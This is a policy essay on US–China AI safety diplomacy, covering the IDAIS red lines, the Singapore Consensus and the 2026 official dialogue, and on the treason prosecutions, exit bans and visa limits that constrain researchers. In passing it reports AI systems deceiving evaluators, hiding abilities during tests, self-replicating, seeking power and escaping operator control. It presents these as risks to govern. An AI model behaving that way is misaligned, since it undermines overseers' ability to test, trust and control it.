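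In 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge launched AIR Net, an international research network, with a statement titled *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance*. The statement describes scientists as independent and asks them to keep "a cautious, critical spirit", report ethical risks promptly and work with industry and government to reduce them, but it does not say what they should do when the government is the source of the risk.

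## Meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists since 2023

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have raised their concerns about AI with foreign colleagues as well as Chinese officials. In October 2023 they convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises the series, and four more meetings had taken place by June 2026. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a joint statement at each meeting, so their requests can be compared with what governments later did.

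### The five IDAIS statements

| Meeting | Main requests | Reported contact with officials |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, shutdown of systems that cross red lines | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five specific red lines | Senior Chinese officials, on the second day |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body for AI safety authorities, proof of safety from developers, research on verification | Policymakers, on the second day |
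| Shanghai, July 2025 | Testing before and after release, red lines that other countries can check, systems that are safe by design | Senior Chinese officials, after the discussions |
| London, 2026 | Joint efforts against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | None |

Nineteen people, four of them at Chinese institutions, signed the first statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories believed AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of ability, including copies of open-source models, and to monitor large data centres. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

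If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. Nobody could do this with a model whose weights are public, and Chinese developers have since released many such models. The signatories also did not say what the red lines were.

They did so in Beijing five months later. Twenty-five people signed this time, 13 of them from China, including Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying. Three senior figures from Chinese AI companies signed too: the heads of Zhipu AI and RealAI, and ByteDance's head of research. Nobody from a leading American developer did. The five red lines were:

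- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
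- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The line on deception protects the others, because a system that can fool its examiners could pass every other test. Only the line on power forbids a kind of behaviour. The rest mostly concern what a system can do, so a developer could cross them by building the system, even if nobody ever misused it. This makes the rules strict but hard to enforce, because a system that fails to copy itself in a test may still be able to do so if the tester tries a different method. The signatories therefore put the burden of proof on developers.

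In Venice the signatories proposed an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that countries adopted a minimum set of precautions, such as registering models. An official from Singapore's media and technology regulator and a researcher at Anthropic both signed. By the Shanghai meeting, the signatories had more evidence about the models. They focused on deception and wrote that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

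The London meeting dealt mainly with the misuse of AI. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expected that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure and developers to strengthen their models' safeguards. They had hoped at the Beijing meeting two years earlier that no system would have such abilities.

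The change may also have made agreement easier. Criminals and terrorists threaten both governments, and each can defend against them without slowing its own developers much, while preventing loss of control could require slowing them considerably. The London signatories still mentioned loss of control, but as one of the broader dangers for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks and the Singapore Consensus

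The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu Ying leads, began Track II talks on AI and national security in 2019. The participants include former officials and military specialists, and they spend much of their time on military uses of AI. They have also compiled a glossary of AI terms to show how each side understands them.

A glossary is useful because negotiators can agree on a sentence while meaning different things by it. For instance, an American who proposes cooperating on "AI safety" may be thinking of models that resist shutdown, while a Chinese official who hears *anquan* may also be thinking of political content. A glossary can keep the two governments from assuming they already agree, though they would still have to decide which subject to discuss.

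Ruwitch (2026) reported in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that several think tanks and universities were running similar talks by September 2026. More talks give scientists more chances to meet, though the same few Chinese participants can end up attending most of the talks.

A larger group met in Singapore in April 2025 at a conference that Singapore's government supported. More than 100 people took part, including researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and staff of several government safety institutes. Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) published the results as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin are among the lead authors, along with Russell and Max Tegmark.

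The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda and contains no government commitments. It divides safety research into three areas: assessing a system's risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use. It compares AI developers to rival aircraft manufacturers, which share safety information because a crash harms the whole industry. The comparison works best for accidents and is less convincing for research that also helps a competitor build a better product or a rival state build a better weapon.

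### Official talks from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. The two sides came to discuss different subjects, and the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one specific norm when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Specialists in Track II talks had discussed the same idea, so they may have helped prepare Chinese officials for it. But the American government had also raised it publicly. In May 2024, a State Department official urged China and Russia to make this commitment, as the United States, Britain and France already had. No available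 document shows Xi or his advisers taking the idea from scientists.

The promise also required little of either government, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine launch its missiles. Neither can inspect the other's command system to check that it is keeping the promise. The statement is valuable mainly because a later government would find it embarrassing to break.

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. They signed nothing on the subject, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain what the new channels would achieve.

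Officials discussed AI on 20 September during trade talks in New York between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one short sentence. Later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments formally established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The American announcement did not define "incident", as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

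The White House said that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, still referred to AI. The difference is probably harmless, but it suggests that work on a shared vocabulary has some value.

In early October 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on what the next session might cover. According to the article, the governments could define and grade serious risks, settle how to report incidents, and give more countries a voice. The reporting rules would need to cover which incidents count, how quickly a government must report them, what information it must share, and what happens if it does not comply. The September announcement had left these questions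 open.

The session was due in November. On 8 October China's foreign ministry declined to say when it would take place or whether senior officials would attend, Wallstreetcn reported. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

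Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

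If Bessent described it accurately, this agreement covers much more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's choice of target is involved in the decision but may not control it. Bessent made the remark in a television interview, which is a poor substitute for an agreed text, and he mentioned other safeguards without describing them.

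No public account of a separate November session seems to have appeared by early December, and it is unclear whether the governments counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised. By then, the dialogue had produced an initial discussion, a plan for an incident channel and a spoken commitment on military AI, but no publicly known shared test, definition of an incident or way to check either country's claims.

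Even limited dialogue may be useful. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. If a model escaped its operators' control, officials who had never spoken to each other might mistake an accident for an attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the Washington summit but thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

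### What reached the governments

The IDAIS scientists presented the Beijing red lines to Chinese officials in March 2024 and the statement on deception in July 2025. The organisers reported that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but did not name them. Officials can show enthusiasm to famous foreign guests without committing to anything, and China has not adopted the red lines as binding rules.

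Parts of the official agenda resemble the scientists' requests, but these ideas were common by 2026. At Ditchley Park the scientists asked governments to track AI incidents, and three years later the United States and China planned a channel for reporting them. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, so officials probably did not need computer scientists to suggest one for AI. The scientists also repeatedly asked for tests before release, which Bessent now wants to discuss. Government institutes in several countries were already testing models, and Chinese officials had begun work in 2025 on a standard for grading AI risks.

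The best evidence of a link between unofficial and official talks is the October article on the coming session. Its author had spoken to leading Track II participants and to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. People close to the Chinese state were therefore listening to Track II participants while the agenda was still open. The article does not show who proposed each topic, and its author may have interviewed the scientists only to support an agenda that officials had already chosen.

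There is also little evidence that the meetings changed anyone's mind. Yao, Zeng and Bengio came to IDAIS because they were already worried. But at Pugwash, the head of the Soviet delegation seems to have changed his mind about missile defence. There is no public case of a Chinese official or company head who had dismissed the risk of losing control of AI, attended a meeting and then argued for tests in China, though someone who had changed their mind might have good reasons not to say so publicly.

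The meetings may matter more for the detail they give to people who already agree. A scientist who wants China to regulate dangerous abilities can cite five red lines with foreign signatures, which an official can consider more easily than a general warning. The signatures also show that Western experts are asking their own governments for the same restrictions, which could reassure an official who suspects that safety is an American excuse to hold China back.

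### Which research rivals can share

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) try to identify the safest subjects for joint research. They ask whether it would advance dangerous abilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols are among the most suitable subjects. Several of them work for the Safe AI Forum or have signed IDAIS statements, so they have reason to hope that cooperation is possible. Sceptics can also use their criteria to decide which projects to refuse.

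One fairly safe project would be to develop a way to check that the model a company uses is the one inspectors tested. The company could run the file containing the model's weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single number in the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint. The company would give inspectors the fingerprint before the test. Later, a device in the data centre would calculate the fingerprint of the model in use, and the inspectors would compare the two.

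Hash functions have been public for decades, so neither country would learn how to build a better model, and the fingerprint does not reveal the weights. It is harder to ensure that the device reads the file that is actually running and that the company has no second, untested model elsewhere. Scientists from both countries could work on these problems using a small public model and ordinary equipment. The risk would rise sharply only if one side asked to install the device in the other's data centres.

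A joint test of whether models can help someone make a dangerous virus would be much riskier. To write it, specialists need difficult questions, correct answers, and knowledge of which steps amateurs usually fail at. Anyone who obtained the test would therefore have part of the instructions for making such a virus, and a developer could use the answers to train a model. Good testers also give a model extra tools or training, because it may not show its full ability at first, and the same techniques can make it more capable.

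The results would also be sensitive, since a rival could learn from an unreleased model's high score what the model's owner could soon do. Joshua Lederberg had raised a similar problem about medical research and germ weapons with Soviet colleagues.

The two countries could still share their methods for such tests. Each could write its own secret questions and test its own models. They could then compare how they chose the questions, how many attempts they allowed and what score would stop a release. This would not prove that either side had reported its results honestly, but it could help a less experienced group avoid a badly designed test.

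### Safety in parallel or a binding agreement

The China specialist Matt Sheehan thinks the two governments should expect little more than this for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did. Meetings would help both learn how to do this and give each some idea of the other's precautions. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

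He argues that this does not require trust. American officials should not simply believe a Chinese official who says that China is testing for a certain risk, but in a long technical conversation they can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about it. Serious thought would not guarantee action, but knowing about it would help the Americans predict what China might do. Without such information, each government is likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety to win the race.

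Sheehan also rejects bargains in which China offers more safety in return for American chips. He thinks a government that takes precautions only as a concession will do so half-heartedly, and that the United States should walk away if this is all China wants. His worry is reasonable for research and testing, which are hard to do well reluctantly, but less persuasive for limits that outsiders can measure. The Soviet Union accepted limits on missiles as part of a bargain, and American satellites could count its silos whether or not it was enthusiastic.

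The case for a binding agreement is strongest where a country loses its lead by being cautious. In the invented example below, each government either tests its models carefully or rushes them out. Each pair of numbers gives the value of the outcome to the United States first, then to China.

| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| The United States rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

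If China is careful, the United States gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If China rushes, the United States gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. The United States therefore does better by rushing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both rush and get 2, although both could have had 3 by being careful. To solve this problem, they would need an agreement and some way to detect cheating. Sharing advice about tests would not solve it, because neither government lacks knowledge.

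Suppose rushing also creates a risk of accidents at home, which lowers its value by 2 for the country that rushes. The United States would then do better by being careful, even without an agreement, because it would get 3 instead of 2 if China were careful and 1 instead of 0 if China rushed. Sheehan's approach fits this second situation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the danger falls on the country that rushes, and whether its leaders believe it does.

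The legal scholar Gilad Abiri has made a smaller proposal that fits the politics of 2026 much better than the international bodies that the scientists proposed in Venice and Shanghai. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that dialogue must not drift towards global governance, and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The proposed bodies are close to what he opposes. In the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system (Abiri 2026, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*). Each government could then write its own rules, and nobody would have to create a new authority.

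Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel may not be enough. It could still make a later agreement easier, since governments that have compared their tests would at least know what they might ask each other to measure. It could also become an excuse to keep talking while both sides avoid the difficult decisions.

### Objections to the talks

Some critics fear that China will use the talks to learn how to build more powerful systems. Sheehan answers that the United States should share only techniques that improve safety much more than capability. For example, he would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary. If "25 per cent safer" means a quarter less risk, the technique would cut a Chinese model's chance of causing a disaster that also harmed Americans from, say, 4 per cent to 3 per cent. Americans might well accept a slightly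 more capable rival in exchange for that reduction.

In practice, nobody can measure either percentage that precisely. Better safeguards may also make a company more willing to release a more powerful model sooner, which would offset some of the gain. Sheehan's rule therefore helps most in clear cases, such as the fingerprint method, and least with tests of dangerous abilities. Yet he considers sharing approaches to these tests one of the most valuable things the talks could achieve. When the technical details are too risky to share, he suggests discussing general approaches instead.

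Former American officials also told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that information flows in both directions and that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. They are probably right, but Chinese officials can hope to learn the same about the United States from American participants. The United States benefits only if it prepares its delegates carefully and learns at least as much as it gives away. The American academy's 1977 panel concluded that its scientists had taught the Soviet side more than they learned.

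Another objection is that Beijing gains publicity whether or not it does anything about safety. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators presented the planned talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the AI race. This irritates American officials but does little damage, since governments usually describe negotiations as a victory. It would be more serious if foreigners took the talks as evidence that Chinese models were safe.

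The history of the Soviet germ-weapons programme gives that concern some support. Lederberg talked at length with doctors who seemed sincere, and came away with a false idea of what had happened in Sverdlovsk. Sheehan expects conversation to reveal only whether the other side understands a risk, not whether it is telling the truth about its actions. A Chinese expert could explain every test for deception correctly without knowing what a military laboratory had built. American officials would need to remember this distinction whenever a meeting went well.

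The Western scientists may also have too little influence at home. No serving American official is known to have signed an IDAIS statement, and none of the five meetings took place in the United States. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most famous participants, work in Canada. By contrast, the American delegation that discussed missile defence in Moscow in 1967 included several past or present members of the president's Science Advisory Committee. If the Chinese participants have better access to officials than the Western ones do, arguments for restraint could reach Beijing more effectively than Washington.

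The scientists' defenders can reply that the Trump administration has begun a dialogue for its own reasons and will need people who can explain what makes a test useful. American scientists can also bypass the White House and work with companies, Congress and state governments. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation with China might be slow, but that California could try it first, build trust and let others follow. Although states cannot negotiate treaties, California can pass laws that bind the developers within its borders, including several of the leading American ones.

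## What researchers now risk in Russia and China

Scientists who meet colleagues from a rival state need to be able to return home safely. Russian physicists who had served the state for their whole careers have found they cannot count on this. Since 2022 the FSB, the KGB's main successor, has arrested Anatoly Maslov, Alexander Shiplyuk and Valery Zvegintsev, all senior researchers at the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk. They studied flight at more than five times the speed of sound, which is useful for designing missiles. Courts have convicted all three of treason.

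Maslov received a 14-year prison sentence in May 2024, two months after a heart attack in detention. That September Shiplyuk, the institute's director, received 15 years for passing secret data to China. He denied the charge and said the information was publicly available online, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian hypersonic flight scientist jailed 15 years for treason* (2024). Pesquisa FAPESP's *Open letter defends Russian scientists arrested for treason* adds that he had shared the material with Chinese colleagues at a scientific conference in Beijing.

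In May 2026 a court in Novosibirsk sentenced Zvegintsev, who was 82, and his co-author Vladislav Galkin to twelve and a half years each on two counts of treason. The case may have begun with an article on gas dynamics in an Iranian journal, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Both men deny guilt, and they remained under house arrest after the verdict. Their appeal opened on 29 October, but the court adjourned it for a medical examination of Galkin.

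T-invariant's *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026) counts 11 physicists whom the security services have pursued over hypersonic research in 11 years, three of whom have died. One of the 11, Alexander Kuranov, testified against Maslov and was sentenced to seven years, although the legal minimum for treason was 12. Scientists therefore have to worry both about what they said abroad and about what a frightened colleague might tell investigators.

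### Clearance that did not protect the authors

A source at the Russian Academy of Sciences told journalists that Zvegintsev's article had passed two expert reviews for classified content, according to Meduza's *Open letter reveals fourth Novosibirsk scientist hit with treason charges* (2023). In an open letter that May, the institute's staff wrote that such reviews had found nothing restricted in any of the three men's material. They complained that the investigators had relied on a different expert, Worldcrunch reports. The Moscow Times (2023) reports that the staff wanted to know who these other experts were and how well qualified they were.

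The letter also explained why the staff could not simply stop talking to foreigners. The state judged their work largely by their publications and conference talks, but the staff now saw that "any paper or presentation can lead to high treason charges". The letter later disappeared from the institute's website.

Friends of the accused wrote it, and the trials were closed, so outsiders cannot check whether the material contained a secret. Either way, clearance evidently gave the scientists little protection. It allowed them to publish but did not stop investigators from asking someone else to assess the material years later, when the political situation had changed. T-invariant links the length of Maslov's sentence to the invasion of Ukraine and the tougher treason laws that followed.

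Russia's good relations with China did not help Shiplyuk. The human-rights group Memorial suggests that FSB officers often name China as the supposed recipient because Russian scientists now have few Western partners they could be accused of helping. Memorial thinks the real reason for Shiplyuk's prosecution was probably his work on an international project called Transhyberian.

After the arrests, young researchers in Novosibirsk met the regional FSB to ask what they could safely do. According to T-invariant, they were told roughly "Just work well and don't do anything bad". A source at the institute knew three young colleagues who had left. Another researcher there thought the KGB had at least tried to prevent leaks, while the FSB arrests people afterwards to meet its targets. The KGB punished scientists too, but a Soviet physicist who was refused a passport learned of the state's objection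 before travelling.

### Chinese exit controls since 2025

Most of China's controls on researchers take effect before they leave the country. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* cites reports from March 2025 that Beijing had advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, officials feared that researchers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire valuable intellectual property, and that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips. The last fear had a precedent in 2018, when Canada arrested the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei at American request.

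Shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, some of its staff began handing in their passports. The stated reason was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. Employers sometimes present such arrangements as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, and The Next Web notes that the difference is unclear in practice.

The best-known exit ban concerns Manus, an AI start-up that its founders had moved from Beijing to Singapore. Meta tried to buy it for about $2 billion in December 2025. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities blocked the purchase and barred two founders from leaving the country. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that studies export controls, dates the reported ban on the chief executive to March 2026.

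That May, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). The restrictions applied to founders, researchers and executives, but heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* notes that it was unclear how far they reached within the industry. Earlier limits had mostly affected managers of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics.

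In September Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the controls to some families. The spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives needed approval even for a short trip, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). This was not a general ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the relatives of everyone already under restriction. Many outlets have repeated the May and September reports, but they mostly rely on Bloomberg, so they add little confirmation.

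### The rules of September 2026

In July 2026, Premier Li Qiang signed a new regulation on leaving and entering China, and it took effect on 15 September. Officials introduced it mainly as an administrative measure. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) describes the regulation's travel warnings at some length but mentions only that it "refines restrictive measures". The text, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), contains several provisions that matter to scientists.

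Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other national departments to stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on export controls, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no time limit for such a ban. It also allows a ban of six months to three years, starting when the person returns, for illegal activities abroad that endanger national security and interests.

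Some press accounts overstate the scope of the technology provision. Prior writes that the authorities can stop specialists from leaving if their expertise threatens technological security, but the provision requires a violation. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) conclude in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and that the order does not create a completely new system of exit approval.

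| | Published rules on technology | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Citizens who break export-control, technology-trade or similar rules | AI specialists whom officials consider strategically important |
| When the restriction applies | After a violation that may endanger industrial or technological security | Before any foreign trip |
| Who decides | National government departments, such as the commerce ministry | Officials, with some employers holding passports |
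| Relatives | Not mentioned in this provision | Some spouses and children need approval |

The anonymous reports could still be accurate, because the state has other ways to keep people in the country. An earlier law let national departments stop a citizen from leaving if the departure might endanger national security or interests. Employers can also refuse permission to travel or keep an employee's passport. Song and Guan distinguish such internal procedures from a formal ban enforced at the border, but a researcher without a passport still cannot attend a meeting abroad. They also warn public officials that approval from their own organisation does not prevent another authority from imposing a ban. This warning can apply to senior scientists, because the legal definition of a public official includes managers of publicly funded universities and research institutes.

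Chinese authorities normally have to tell the person they stop, in writing, the facts and reasons behind the decision and how to appeal. Article 6 allows them to withhold this information if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so researchers stopped for security reasons may never learn why. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the relevant terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will know how China applies the rules only once there are cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

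### Whether safety researchers have been stopped

The people known to be affected are the founders of a start-up and staff at AI companies. Prior, The Next Web and Newtalk do not identify anyone as an AI safety researcher. This is weak evidence that safety researchers are unaffected, since someone refused permission to travel may tell a foreign host that the dates do not suit. Many company researchers also work on both safety and capability, so a travel restriction could affect safety work without anyone saying so.

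Some safety specialists can still travel. Concordia visited OpenAI weeks after the new rules took effect. But Concordia does not build frontier models, so its visit does not show that someone from DeepSeek could have made the same trip.

China's proposed export controls on tools for finding software flaws might also make technical safety work riskier, because safety researchers use similar tools to test whether a model could help hackers. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether a conversation or remote access to a computer could count as sending controlled technology abroad. If the proposal becomes law, a researcher who explains such a test in detail at a foreign workshop might need an export licence, and presenting without one could be grounds for a ban under Article 4.

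### Prosecutions, visas and accusations in the United States

Chinese researchers and their American colleagues also have reasons to worry about the US government. In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. The department soon extended it to university scientists, accusing many of them of hiding Chinese jobs or grants rather than of spying. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2021) identified 77 cases. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of all defendants had pleaded guilty or been found guilty.

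Many of the remaining cases were still open, and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. But several prominent cases against academics failed. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five Chinese researchers whom they had accused of concealing military ties on visa applications. That September a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A jury did convict the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences.

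The department ended the initiative in February 2022, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias. By then it had affected many people besides the defendants. In a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists at American universities, the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, and the University of Arizona found that 42 per cent of those of Chinese descent felt racially profiled by the US government, compared with about 9 per cent of other scientists. The survey did not measure how investigators chose their cases, but scientists who feel watched may decline invitations even if they are not under investigation.

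American defendants had much better protection than the Novosibirsk physicists, because they could contest their cases in public, and judges and juries sometimes rejected the charges. Even so, a scientist can lose a job and years of work before winning in court. Chinese colleagues who hear about such a case may conclude that ordinary collaboration is dangerous in America too.

Visas are another obstacle. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had ties to institutions that supported China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. The ban applied to student and exchange visas, not directly to the business visas that people often use for short conferences. In May 2025 the administration announced that it would revoke the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields,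 though Trump soon said that Chinese students were welcome. Such reversals make it hard for a host to promise that a guest will get in.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using it to build competing models. American companies may reasonably fear that engineers from the accused firms will use a safety meeting to learn more about American models. Those engineers may fear that American officials will question them about their employers. As in the years after the Cox Report, an accusation against an institution can make its staff unwelcome even if nobody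 accuses them personally.

### How these pressures change a meeting

Company researchers are probably the hardest to bring to meetings abroad. They know the most about unreleased models, and both the reported Chinese restrictions and the American accusations focus on them. The Chinese company figures who signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing might now need official approval to attend a similar meeting in London. Professors and policy specialists could go instead, but they cannot say whether a company would delay a release because of a failed test.

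Controls also affect who speaks even when nobody is refused permission. A university may nominate its most cautious professor to avoid a dispute with officials, and a junior researcher may not apply. Researchers face more pressure if they think an unwelcome remark could stop a spouse or child from leaving the country, as well as jeopardize their own conference trip.

Participants who do attend have good reason to say only what they have already published. That is enough for discussing general risks but much less useful for discussing failed safeguards. If a Chinese tester knows that a model hid its abilities during an evaluation, foreign colleagues would want to know which test exposed this, what the model could do and whether the company changed its plans. Each answer might reveal a commercial secret or controlled technology, so it is safer for the tester to say that deception is a serious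 problem, which those colleagues already believe.

American participants may hold back too. A scientist of Chinese descent might avoid a private dinner with Chinese colleagues, where people often speak more openly than in the formal sessions. Company lawyers may tell researchers not to discuss anything that could help a competitor. The two groups can then spend a day exchanging published papers, each assuming that the other has nothing more to say.

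A Chinese participant who publishes nothing about a meeting may have found it useless, or may have written a confidential report for an official. A participant who returns persuaded of an idea might also wait to repeat it until a leader has used it. Foreign organisers therefore cannot judge their influence by what participants say in public, and asking participants about confidential advice could put them at risk.

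### What foreign hosts can do

Meeting in China, as IDAIS has done twice, avoids the problem of exit permission and lets more company staff and officials attend. But Chinese participants may speak less freely there, because officials can more easily observe the meeting and question people afterwards. Foreigners face some danger too. In September 2026, the US State Department warned Americans to be more careful in mainland China because of exit bans and the risk of unjust detention, according to Prior. Americans worried about getting home may also avoid difficult subjects.

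Meeting in a third country such as Singapore avoids the need for American visas and makes it easier for both sides to talk outside the official sessions. Chinese researchers still need permission to attend, and officials may be most likely to grant it to those they trust to say little. Hosts can hold some meetings in China to reach more people and others abroad for franker discussion, though conversations in a foreign hotel may not be private. A Soviet delegate to Pugwash, for example, might have been sitting beside a colleague who reported to the KGB. Video calls avoid travel, but participants cannot be sure who is listening, and sharing controlled technology online may still be illegal.

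Hosts should take more care with invitations under the new rules. Article 3 makes whoever issues an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy, and officials may ask the traveller for documents and electronic data. A host who disguises a meeting about dangerous AI as a general academic visit could get the guest into trouble. An accurate letter protects the guest better, but it also lets officials know what the meeting is about, and they may refuse permission or instruct the guest on what to say.

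Letting participants approve the wording of a public statement lets them remove phrases that would be dangerous at home. Hosts can also let them check quotations, photographs and the list of names. But when the wording has been adjusted for safety, a signature reveals less about what a person believes. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a delegate agrees with a proposal. If 90 per cent of those who agree would sign it and 10 per cent of those who disagree would, a signature raises the chance to 90 per cent. If officials have approved a milder text and expect delegates to sign, the share of those who disagree but sign might rise to 60 per cent. If 90 per cent of those who agree still sign, the chance that a signer agrees is then 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent. Hosts should therefore not treat an approved statement as proof of conviction.

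Approval of the text does not fully protect the signers either. Song and Guan advise key technical staff to check in advance whether material is subject to export controls and to keep records of that review. This is sensible because a record may persuade an employer or an official that the researcher acted in good faith. But passing such reviews did not protect the Novosibirsk physicists. It is safer for a host to keep sensitive details out of the meeting, although this also excludes some of the most useful evidence about how models fail.

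Hosts should also avoid praising approved intermediaries as dissidents. A foreign speaker who says that a Chinese professor bravely defied the party might mean it as a compliment, but an official could read it as an accusation. People treated as opponents can face severe punishment. In April 2023 police detained the human-rights lawyer Yu Wensheng and his wife, Xu Yan, on their way to meet European Union diplomats in Beijing. Both went to prison. In June 2026, after their release, the authorities stopped them and their son from leaving China on national-security grounds, according to Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026). Yu's situation was very different from that of a professor who advises ministries, but it shows why such a professor might not want foreigners to call them a dissident.

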